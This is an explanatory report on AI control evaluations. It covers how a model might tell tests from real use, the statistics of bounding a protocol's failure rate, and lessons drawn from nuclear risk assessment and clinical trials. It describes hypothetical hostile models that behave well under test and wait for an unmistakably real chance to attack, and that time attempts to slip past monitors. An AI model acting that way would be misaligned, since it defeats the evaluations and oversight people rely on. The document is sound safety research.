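A model could also recognise a test by the limits on the harm it can do, and this clue is much harder to remove than exam-style questions or suspicious file names. Evaluators have to limit the damage an untrusted model can do in a test, but in real use the model needs some power over the world to be useful. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a post on an online forum, calls this difference the shift from safe to dangerous. A capable model could look for signs that its actions have real effects, and behave well until it finds them. Giving the model real power to do harm in a test would remove the clue, but would be dangerous.

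The same problem makes it hard to measure how well a model can tell tests from real use. The direct way would be to let the model explore both and see whether it can distinguish them, but the developer is trying to avoid letting an untrusted model explore a real workplace. Studying a weaker model that is already in use is cheaper and safer, but that model probably isn't trying very hard to work out whether it is being tested.

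The post proposes using people instead. A team of trusted experts would work in some test environments and in others with real access to coding tools, computing clusters and the internet, and would try to tell them apart. They would also train a model to classify the records of their sessions, because language models pick up patterns in text that people miss. If the team and its classifier failed, that would be some evidence that an AI system no more capable than human experts would fail too.

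The reasoning is by analogy and has a gap, as acknowledged in the post, because the classifier only reads what the people did, whereas a model might use its sensitivity to text to decide where to look. The experiments would also be expensive, and according to the post, the approach isn't expected to work for systems far beyond human ability.

A reader of the post raised another objection. A hostile model needs to attack only once, so it can wait for a situation that nobody could plausibly have faked. There may be a few such situations among a billion real uses, and evaluators, who run far fewer tests, can't know how convincing the most convincing one will be. OpenAI's simulation doesn't resolve this objection. Most of its evidence comes from chat, where a reply is only text and replaying a conversation is about as safe as the original. Williams and colleagues caution that their results aren't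 evidence about models with radically new abilities to act.

If a model waits like this, tests of its inclinations give neither a correct ranking nor a correct estimate of risk, because the model scores zero, just as a harmless one does. A control evaluation avoids this tie by instructing the model to attack. But a model that attacks only when the situation is unmistakably real will attack in the situations least like the test, where the protocol's measured failure rate and its place in the ranking are both least likely to hold.

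## Can a test yield a probability of catastrophe?

Even a perfectly accurate failure rate in use is only one of the numbers behind a probability of catastrophe. For a single opportunity,

probability of catastrophe = P(model is hostile) × P(it attempts harm, if hostile) × P(the attempt succeeds) × P(success is catastrophic)

If these are 10%, 50%, 2% and 10%, the result is 1 in 10,000. A control evaluation measures the 2%, and estimates of the other three have to come from elsewhere.

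### Where the other numbers would come from

The probability of hostility is hard to estimate because each new model is a single case. Tests of a model's inclinations are relevant, but a hostile model that recognises them can pass them. A developer could also look at its track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for a development method that has worked n times out of n. Someone who starts with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). If a developer knew that its last ten models were harmless, the formula would give a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is hostile. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. AI developers also can't be sure that the earlier models were harmless.

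A company could estimate how often a hostile model would act by counting the attempts its safeguards catch and correcting for those they miss, but this fails if the model is waiting for a better moment and has made no attempts. The rate also depends on the protocol, since a model that expects to get caught may never try. A company therefore can't estimate the rate once and reuse it for every protocol.

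Risk analysts build scenarios to model the step from success to catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability for each step. Analysts can work forward from an initial event or backward from a disaster to its possible causes. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that for catastrophic AI risks, both the scenarios' structure and the values of their key parameters are often contested.

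Errors in these numbers can easily outweigh the error in the failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is typically off by a factor of 3 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and each of the other three numbers by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 63. Measuring the failure rate perfectly would only reduce that to about 54.

With many opportunities, hostility matters even more. Copies of a model presumably share its aims, so the model is either hostile in all of them or in none. The probability of at least one catastrophe in N attempts is then

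P(hostile) × [1 − (1 − success rate × P(success is catastrophic))^N]

With the same 10%, 2% and 10%, a thousand attempts give an 8.6% probability of catastrophe. More attempts would bring it closer to 10%, the probability that the model is hostile. With enough attempts, the risk depends almost entirely on that probability, which the control evaluation didn't measure.

### How many clean trials are enough?

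The failure rate itself is also hard to measure once it has to be very low. If a protocol's failure rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

3,000 attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, a model that makes 10,000 attempts in real use would succeed about ten times on average and would have a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once.

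| Clean trials | Upper limit per attempt | Upper limit for at least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

The true failure rate after 3,000 clean trials may well be far below the limit, but the trials can't rule out a rate at which eventual success is nearly certain. Keeping the total probability under 1% requires a limit of one in a million per attempt, which takes about 3 million clean trials.

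The other factors change how much testing a company needs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case that divides a total risk among causes and allows less than 1 in 40,000 for harm from a scheming AI agent. If the chance of scheming were 1%, and every successful attempt counted as such harm, a scheming agent's chance of succeeding at least once would have to stay below 1 in 400. Testing for that takes 1,200 clean trials if the agent gets one attempt, and 12 million if it gets 10,000. Someone who put the chance of scheming at 10% would need ten times as many trials in each case.

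A large company might be able to afford millions of trials, but making them independent is harder. BashArena has only 2,548 combinations of main task and side task, so 3 million trials would repeat each one nearly 1,200 times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a safety system for a nuclear power plant and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. The paper derives more cautious limits that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

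All the trials in a control evaluation rely on the same red team's ideas. If there is a 5% chance that the red team missed a strategy that nearly always works and that a hostile model would find, then the chance that the model eventually succeeds is at least about 5%, however many trials the company runs without a successful attack.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

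*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure is a poor basis for an estimate.

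Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect test. For one who starts out ignorant in a particular mathematical sense,

chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the test. After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and a system needs a billion perfect hours to have an even chance of another billion. Counting attempts instead of hours, 3,000 clean trials give a 23% chance that the next 10,000 attempts all fail. Raising that to 99% takes 990,000 clean trials, which is the same order of magnitude as the 3 million from the 3/n rule.

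An observer who starts with some knowledge of the system can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior belief. In one of their examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in that level of reliability before testing begins.

Fixing flaws as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini show data from the debugging of a command-and-control system in which the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing grew nearly 12-fold. The flaws that cause frequent failures turn up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and each causes fewer failures. A fix can also introduce a new flaw, so a blue team that repairs its protocol after a successful attack can't simply add the old clean trials to the new ones.

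Another approach is to multiply the failure rates of several safeguards, but this assumes that they fail independently. If two monitors each miss 1% of attempts, and their misses are independent, both miss the same attempt once in 10,000. But some attempts are harder to spot than others. Suppose each monitor misses a random half of the most difficult 2% of attempts and catches the rest. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss the same attempt 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the rate for independent misses. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program found this kind of dependence, and according to Butler and Finelli, no feasible experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Monitors built on similar AI models may be even more likely to fail together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan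 et al., 2025) lists shared vulnerabilities among similar models as one of six main ways in which groups of AI agents fail.

Butler and Finelli describe a case in which testing works. If a system receives an input only once a month, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing for the same flight requirement takes only 16 days. They set this case aside because flight software has to respond many times a second. But control evaluations might sometimes resemble it, because a company can limit how many real opportunities for harm a model gets. If there are ten such opportunities in a year instead of 10,000, then 3,000 clean trials are enough to bound the year's total risk below 1%, provided the trials are representative of those ten opportunities.

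### When getting caught ends the attempts

The sampling arithmetic so far lets the model go on trying whatever happens. In practice, a company that caught its model attempting serious harm might well stop using it. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability s and gets caught with probability c, and that otherwise the model tries again. Its chance of succeeding before it gets caught is

s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c)

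If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection, the probability that the model succeeds before it is detected is 1/21, or 4.8%, however many attempts it would otherwise make. The safety score that Olmo and colleagues report is one minus this probability.

Detection greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. With c at 20%, keeping the chance of eventual success under 1% requires s to be below about 0.2%, which roughly 1,500 trials without a success can show. Without detection, it took 3 million trials to show that the chance of a success over 10,000 attempts was under 1%.

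The absolute probability from the formula can also stay the same in a new setting even when both s and c change. If both are half as large in real use, the result is still 4.8%. This could happen if half of the attempts in real use broke down early, before they could succeed or attract attention.

Often the two rates won't change together. Busy employees may overlook alerts that researchers would have followed up, so c falls, and s rises because some attempts that would have been caught now succeed. If c drops to 5% and s rises to 2%, eventual success goes from 4.8% to 29%. A patient model could get a similar effect by choosing when to act. If it acts only when success and detection are equally likely, its chance of eventual success is 50%, even if such moments are rare and the average over all tasks looks excellent.

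The company also has to act on each detection. If it withdraws the model after only one detection in four, perhaps because the others look like ordinary mistakes, the effective detection rate is 5% and the chance of eventual success is 17%. And attempts have to come one after another. If 100 copies of the model act before anyone has reviewed the first alert, and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and detection comes too late to stop them.

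### Oversampling dangerous cases

When direct sampling takes too many trials, statisticians can make the rare event common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to harmful answers from language models. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then give each answer a weight:

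weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability of the answer from the altered model

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in 10, so each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 50 times, which gives (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or the correct 1 in 10,000. 500 samples from the real model would most likely contain no harmful answer.

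Angell and colleagues compared these importance-sampling estimates with the results of sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, using five models. The two methods mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. The ranking of two models also reversed as the number of samples per request increased.

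The method depends on the altered model being able to produce every harmful answer the real one could, and on a judge that recognises harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge misses. The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a request. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request, but 1.5 in 1,000 for an innocent rewording of it.

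Evaluators can oversample tasks as well as answers. Suppose a protocol fails on 30% of attempts when a certain opening for harm is present, and the opening occurs in one task out of 1,000. A test containing only such tasks would measure the 30% efficiently, and weighting by 1/1,000 would give a failure rate of 0.03% for a model that attacks on randomly chosen tasks. But a hostile model that waits for the opening would succeed 30% of the time. The weighting requires knowing how often each case will occur in real use, and evaluators can't know this when the attacker chooses when to act. They would do better to report the 30% separately.

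*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that approaches the rare event in steps, in this case finding prompts that make a model write at enormous length or repeat itself. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate.

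This works only if we can measure how close a response comes to the target, and if milder cases lead to the severe ones. There might be no sign of a protocol's one hidden flaw until an attack succeeds. The random prompts came from a mathematical construction and don't resemble what people write. The probabilities also varied a lot with the construction. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

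### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. For each request in a test set, they measure the probability p that the model responds in the harmful way, even if it never does so in a single try. They convert this into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many measurements, suggests that among the highest scores,

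log(share of requests scoring above x) ≈ a × x + b

This is a straight line, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the highest score expected by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They can then use a test with 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 100,000.

The researchers tried this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. In a broader set of forecasts of the single worst request, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error in that set was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, produced forecasts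 that were too low 72% of the time.

The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data and on the test including the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment requests from the same source and considered only attackers who don't adapt. Angell and colleagues later made accurate forecasts from their own estimates, but they split one collection of reworded requests at random, which guarantees that the two parts are alike.

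Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They show that a rare kind of input can cause such underestimates. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while 10 billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. The line describes only the prompts in the test, so a better line would not help if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones.

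One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial environments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is promising for accidents, but strategies that a red team has not discovered are a more difficult case, because they need not follow the same trend as the strategies in the test, however regular that trend is.

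Safety during testing is still a practical argument for extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that importance sampling deliberately produces many severe failures, which may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Extrapolation can use near misses, which are safer to collect.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

The simplest way to allow for the difference between a test and real use is to multiply the measured failure rate by a safety factor. A company that measures a rate of 0.1% might use a factor of ten and plan for 1%. This gives a valid upper limit if the true rate is never more than ten times the measured one, so the company needs evidence for the factor it chooses.

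A company could base its safety factor on the errors in past forecasts. The worst of Williams and colleagues' 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. If the company used 21 as its safety factor, there would be about a 1 in 21 chance that the next forecast missed by even more, provided the next error came from the same population as the other 20. However, errors in forecasting ordinary misbehaviour are doubtful evidence about attacks, and nobody has a comparable record for control evaluations. If a protocol never failed in the test, its estimated failure rate is zero, and multiplying by a safety factor leaves it at zero. The company would have to multiply the upper limit of 3/n instead.

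Other engineers usually build the margin into the test conditions. They design a bridge for more weight than it will carry, then expect it to hold under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini write that this reasoning works only if the source of stress can be identified and the system responds to it continuously. Software normally meets neither condition, because it fails on particular combinations of events and can handle a heavy load before failing on a light one.

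The attacker's ability in a control evaluation is closer to stress, and evaluators already exaggerate it on purpose. This gives a margin against attackers who can do only some of what the red team can, but not against attackers with different abilities, such as a model with a skill that nobody on the red team has. Applying the margin to the attacker therefore seems more defensible than multiplying the result, but only for attackers who are weaker than the red team in every respect that matters.

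### Bounds and best estimates

A safety factor and the 3/n rule both give conservative bounds that the true value probably doesn't exceed. A best estimate should be about as likely to be too high as too low. A company needs a bound to decide whether it can rule out a disaster, but it needs a best estimate to compare the risk with other risks or with the benefits.

Multiplying upper limits can give a figure that is far too high. Suppose each of the four factors in the probability of catastrophe has a 95% upper limit at ten times its best estimate. The product of the four limits is 10,000 times the product of the best estimates, but all four factors are very unlikely to be that high at once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% limit for the product is only 100 times the best estimate. If the errors have a common cause, such as a model that is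 more capable than anyone realised, the correct limit is between 100 and 10,000 times the best estimate.

The best estimate, by contrast, understates the risk. In the same example, the average over all the possible values is about 50 times the best estimate, because the few very high values contribute most of it. A company that weighs harms by their probability should use that average. If it used the best estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, it would accept far too much risk.

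Bounds can also mislead when companies use them to compare protocols. If one protocol has had 300 clean trials and another 3,000, their upper bounds are 1% and 0.1%. The tenfold difference reflects only the amount of testing, and the protocol with the higher bound may be safer.

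## How do nuclear safety and medicine treat relative and absolute risk?

Nuclear engineers estimate accident rates for plants that almost never have accidents, and doctors apply trial results to patients unlike those in the trials. Both fields have spent decades working out when to trust relative and absolute estimates of risk.

### How engineers calculate a core-damage frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare disaster into steps that are common enough to estimate one at a time. For a nuclear plant the disaster is usually core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, describe the two diagrams engineers use. An event tree traces what could follow from one mishap, while a fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce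 it.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years. The event tree branches on whether the emergency generators start and, if they don't, on whether a steam-driven pump keeps the core cool. If the generators fail one time in 200 and the pump one time in 50, then

frequency of this sequence = 0.1 per year × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1 in 100,000 per year

The figure for the generators comes from a fault tree. The plant has two generators, each of which fails to start one time in 20, and it loses emergency power only if both fail. If they fail independently, that happens one time in 400. Contaminated fuel could also stop both at once, and if that happens one time in 400, the total is about one in 200. An engineer who overlooked this shared cause would estimate only half the actual risk.

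The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. Engineers state it per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to make the first estimate of accident risk for a whole nuclear plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a reactor had thousands of safety components, and Rasmussen proposed to add up the probabilities of the many chains of failures among them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had since taken over regulation of nuclear plants, published the result in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC announced in a press release that nuclear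 plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis and colleagues found the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Some of the study's choices exaggerated the risk, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Others probably understated it, such as its treatment of failures with a shared cause, and the reviewers had no way to compare the two effects. Harold Lewis repeated the point on television in *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

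The study had defended its method with a chart of 50 cases in which predicted failure rates were within a factor of four of the observed ones. The reviewers pointed out that these cases were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component. Accurate predictions for such devices were weak evidence that the method would work for a whole reactor.

Lewis and colleagues rated the study's relative results more highly. They counted its information about the relative probabilities of different accident sequences among its main successes, and wanted the NRC to use it much more in setting priorities. The study had traced the largest share of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which the affected plants had already dealt with. Dealing with the valve problem was worthwhile whether the total core-melt risk was 1 in 20,000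 or 1 in 2,000.

The NRC accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The accompanying instructions barred staff from estimating absolute failure probabilities for parts of a plant without adequate data. Staff could still use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs or requirements, if they took the reviewers' criticisms into account.

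Relative results were not always more reliable than absolute ones, though. The reviewers were not convinced by the study's relative claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk. For earthquakes, the study had used a faulty formula for the chance that several safety systems fail together. Other researchers, using different assumptions, had found that earthquakes might matter a lot. The formula's error interacted with the type of accident, since it affected the estimate for earthquakes much more than the one for broken pipes.

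### Predicted and observed accidents

The record in 1978 was too short to test the prediction. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3/n rule, that is compatible with any rate up to 1 in 100 per reactor-year, which is 200 times the study's estimate.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At the predicted rate, there was about a 2% chance of such an accident in 400 reactor-years. The accident began with a small loss of coolant through a valve stuck open, and the operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. The *Reactor Safety Study* had named small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The accident cast some doubt on the study's total but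 supported part of its ranking.

It was stronger evidence against those who thought the total too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews for the Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research body. It agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. Dividing the core-melt rate by 12 would give 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, or about a 0.2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years.

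One accident is too few to estimate the rate of core melts precisely. American plants have now run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years, and a single core melt in that time is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 900 reactor-years to one in 200,000. The original estimate is well inside that range.

The worldwide record is longer but harder to interpret. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have had core melts in the three best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*. At the study's rate, the expected number would be one, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance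 of three or more would be about 8%.

Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the accident record is enough to rule out the industry's predictions with very high confidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by plant workers than experience shows, which would make predicted accident rates too low. If so, comparisons between reactor designs are also skewed, because a design that depends on its operators will look safer than it should next to one that doesn't.

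There are fair objections to using the accident record as a forecast. The *Reactor Safety Study* analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Plants have also changed after each accident, so an average over 20,000 reactor-years may not describe any plant running today. These objections do less to defend the estimates of total risk, because an assessment that omits a large enough tsunami gives a total that is too low even if every number in it is right. Lewis and colleagues had warned that no set of event trees can be mathematically complete.

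### Judging a change and the total together

The NRC kept using risk assessment despite the doubts about its totals. After a 1995 policy statement in favour of wider use, it issued RG 1.174, a guide for plant owners who want to change something about an approved plant, such as how often they test a valve. The guide, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, first appeared in 1998, and the current revision dates from 2018. Owners first estimate how much the change would add to the core-damage frequency, and that estimate determines how much they have to show about the plant's total frequency.

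| Calculated change in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | What the owner must show about the total |
|---|---|
| Decrease | Nothing |
| Increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Nothing, unless there are signs that it is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | That it is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

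A second set of limits, each ten times stricter, applies to the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity. The NRC describes the boundaries as approximate and doesn't decide on the numbers alone. A change must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and the owner has to monitor the change's effects.

The guide says a change in risk needs less evidence than a total because it involves only part of the model, so fewer uncertain assumptions matter. Suppose a plant's calculated total risk is 3 in 100,000 but leaves out fires, which add another 5 in 100,000. The owner wants to test some pumps less often, which adds 5 in 10 million. If those pumps make no difference in a fire, the increase is the same whether or not the analysis includes fires. Subtracting the old plant's risk from the new plant's removes everything the two have in common, including risks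 that nobody has modelled. The NRC suggests designing changes so that they don't affect the parts of the plant that the analysis leaves out.

Even an estimated change in risk has to be accurate in absolute terms. If the pumps fail ten times as often as the model assumes, the real increase could be 5 in a million, and the owner should also have had to show the plant's total risk. The total matters because small increases can accumulate, and because the owner of a plant that is already dangerous should be looking for ways to reduce its risk. The NRC says it chose this restrictive policy partly because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

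### Risk ratios, risk differences and odds ratios

Medical researchers usually compare treatments on a different scale. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack over some period, compared with 15% of those who take a drug.

- The relative risk is 15 / 20, or 0.75, so the drug reduces the risk by 25%.
- The risk difference is 5 points, which means that treating 100 patients prevents five heart attacks.
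- The odds ratio compares the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 15/85 with the drug and 20/80 without it, so the ratio is about 0.71.

To advise a particular group of patients, doctors commonly take the relative effect from the trials and the baseline, the risk without the drug, from the group itself:

expected benefit = local baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

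A drug that reduces the relative risk of heart attack by 25% prevents five heart attacks per 100 patients with a baseline risk of 20%, but 0.5 per 100 patients with a baseline risk of 2%. If the drug has troublesome side effects, it could be well worth taking for the first group but not the second, even though the same trial result applies to both.

The predicted risk with treatment depends on which measure is carried over unchanged from the trial. This table shows the prediction for each of the three measures.

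| Baseline risk | Same relative risk | Same odds ratio | Same risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −3% (impossible) |
| 20% (the trial) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 45% | 51% | 55% |

The relative risk and the odds ratio give nearly the same estimate of a treatment's benefit when the baseline risk is low. At a baseline risk of 60%, the relative risk gives an estimate of 15 heart attacks prevented per 100 people, while the odds ratio gives 9.

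A company could use the same procedure for protocols. Suppose a simple reference protocol fails on 20% of attempts in a shared test setting and a stricter one fails on 0.4%, a fiftieth as often. The company runs only the reference protocol on its own kind of work and finds a failure rate of 30%. If the ratio holds, the stricter protocol should fail on about 0.6% of attempts there. With 500 attempts, the 30% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The same 500 attempts against the stricter protocol would produce about three failures, too few to estimate its failure rate well but enough to check the prediction. If there were 15 failures, the company would know the ratio had not carried over.

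The local baseline is harder to measure for AI control than for medicine. A hospital's records show how often its patients have heart attacks. A company has no such record of attacks by its AI models, so it has to stage them, and staging them doesn't measure how often a model would attack.

### Which measure stays the same?

The procedure depends on the relative effect being about the same in both groups, and medical researchers have enough trials to check this. Schmid and colleagues (1998) examined 115 meta-analyses, each pooling the trials of one treatment, to see whether the effect changed with the baseline risk. The risk difference changed significantly in 31% of them, the relative risk in 13% and the odds ratio in 14%. Deeks (2002) compared the measures in 551 meta-analyses and also found both ratios more consistent on average than the risk difference. Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002)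 found the ratios reasonably constant across baseline risks and suggested that doctors combine the relative risk with a patient's expected risk.

So ratios are the better default, but the evidence doesn't show that they are constant. Many meta-analyses contain only a few small trials, which could easily miss a real change, so 13% is probably an underestimate. The figures are also averages over many treatments, while a doctor needs to know about a particular one.

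Since 2020, researchers have disagreed more sharply about which ratio to use. Doi and colleagues argue in *Questionable Utility of the Relative Risk in Clinical Research* that researchers should prefer the odds ratio because the relative risk depends on the baseline. A 60% risk can increase by a factor of at most 1.67, whereas a 2% risk can increase by a factor of 50. The relative risk also depends on which outcome researchers count. In the example, the share of patients who avoid a heart attack rises from 80% to 85%, a ratio of 1.06. Applying that ratio to the group with a 60% baseline predicts that 57.5% will have heart attacks with the drug, instead of the 45% predicted by the ratio for having a heart attack. The odds ratio gives the same prediction whichever outcome is counted.

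Critics replied that the odds ratio isn't necessarily constant just because it is free of these limits. Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that it also varied with baseline risk in many meta-analyses, and recommended modelling the baseline and the effect together.

Another problem with the odds ratio is that its overall value can differ from its value in each kind of work, even when those separate values are identical. This matters for protocols because companies differ in their mix of work. Suppose a safeguard reduces the failure rate from 50% to 10% in coding and from 90% to 50% in database work. The odds ratio is 1/9 in each. With equal amounts of both, the overall failure rate falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds ratio is about 1/5.4. The overall relative risk is 0.43, which lies between the separate values of 0.20 for coding and 0.56 for database work.

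The choice between the two ratios hardly matters for protocols that rarely fail, because the ratios are almost equal at low rates. It matters when the baseline is an unprotected model whose attacks succeed most of the time. Using a reference protocol with a fairly low failure rate avoids the problem, but measuring that rate takes more attempts. Nobody has done for protocols what Schmid and Deeks did for drugs, so the choice of a ratio rests on analogy and on the multiplicative model described earlier.

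### When two treatments look equally good

Drug companies often test a new drug against an established one instead of a placebo, hoping to show that it is about as good. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, explains that two drugs also look alike if neither worked in the trial. Similar results are therefore evidence of the new drug's effectiveness only if the trial had assay sensitivity, which is the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

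A trial that finds a clear difference between treatments has shown its assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect such a difference. If a trial finds no difference, evidence of its assay sensitivity has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier trials of similar design in which the established drug reliably beat a placebo. Even effective drugs can lack this evidence. According to the FDA, standard treatments for depression and several other conditions certainly work, yet well-run trials regularly fail to show it.

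Carelessness makes the problem worse, because the two groups become more alike when patients skip their pills or doctors misdiagnose them. Researchers who hope to find equality have less reason to prevent such errors than those who hope to find a difference.

The most direct remedy is a trial with three groups, one receiving the new drug, one the established drug and one a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, that shows the trial can detect an effect. The placebo group also shows how large each drug's effect is compared with no drug, whereas a trial of only the two drugs shows how they compare with each other.

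Control evaluations have the same weakness. Suppose two protocols each fail on 3% of attempts. Both may be stopping nearly every attack, or the red team's model may be so poor at the harmful task that it would succeed only 3% of the time without any safeguards. A third set of runs without a protocol would show which is true. If the model succeeds 60% of the time in those runs, each protocol prevents 95% of the successes. If it succeeds only 3% of the time, the evaluation provides no evidence of how well either protocol works.

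Evaluators can add this comparison more easily than doctors can. Giving patients a placebo is generally unethical when an existing treatment would prevent death or lasting injury. A control evaluation uses a harmless stand-in for the real harm, so the only downside of the unprotected runs is the computing time they take.

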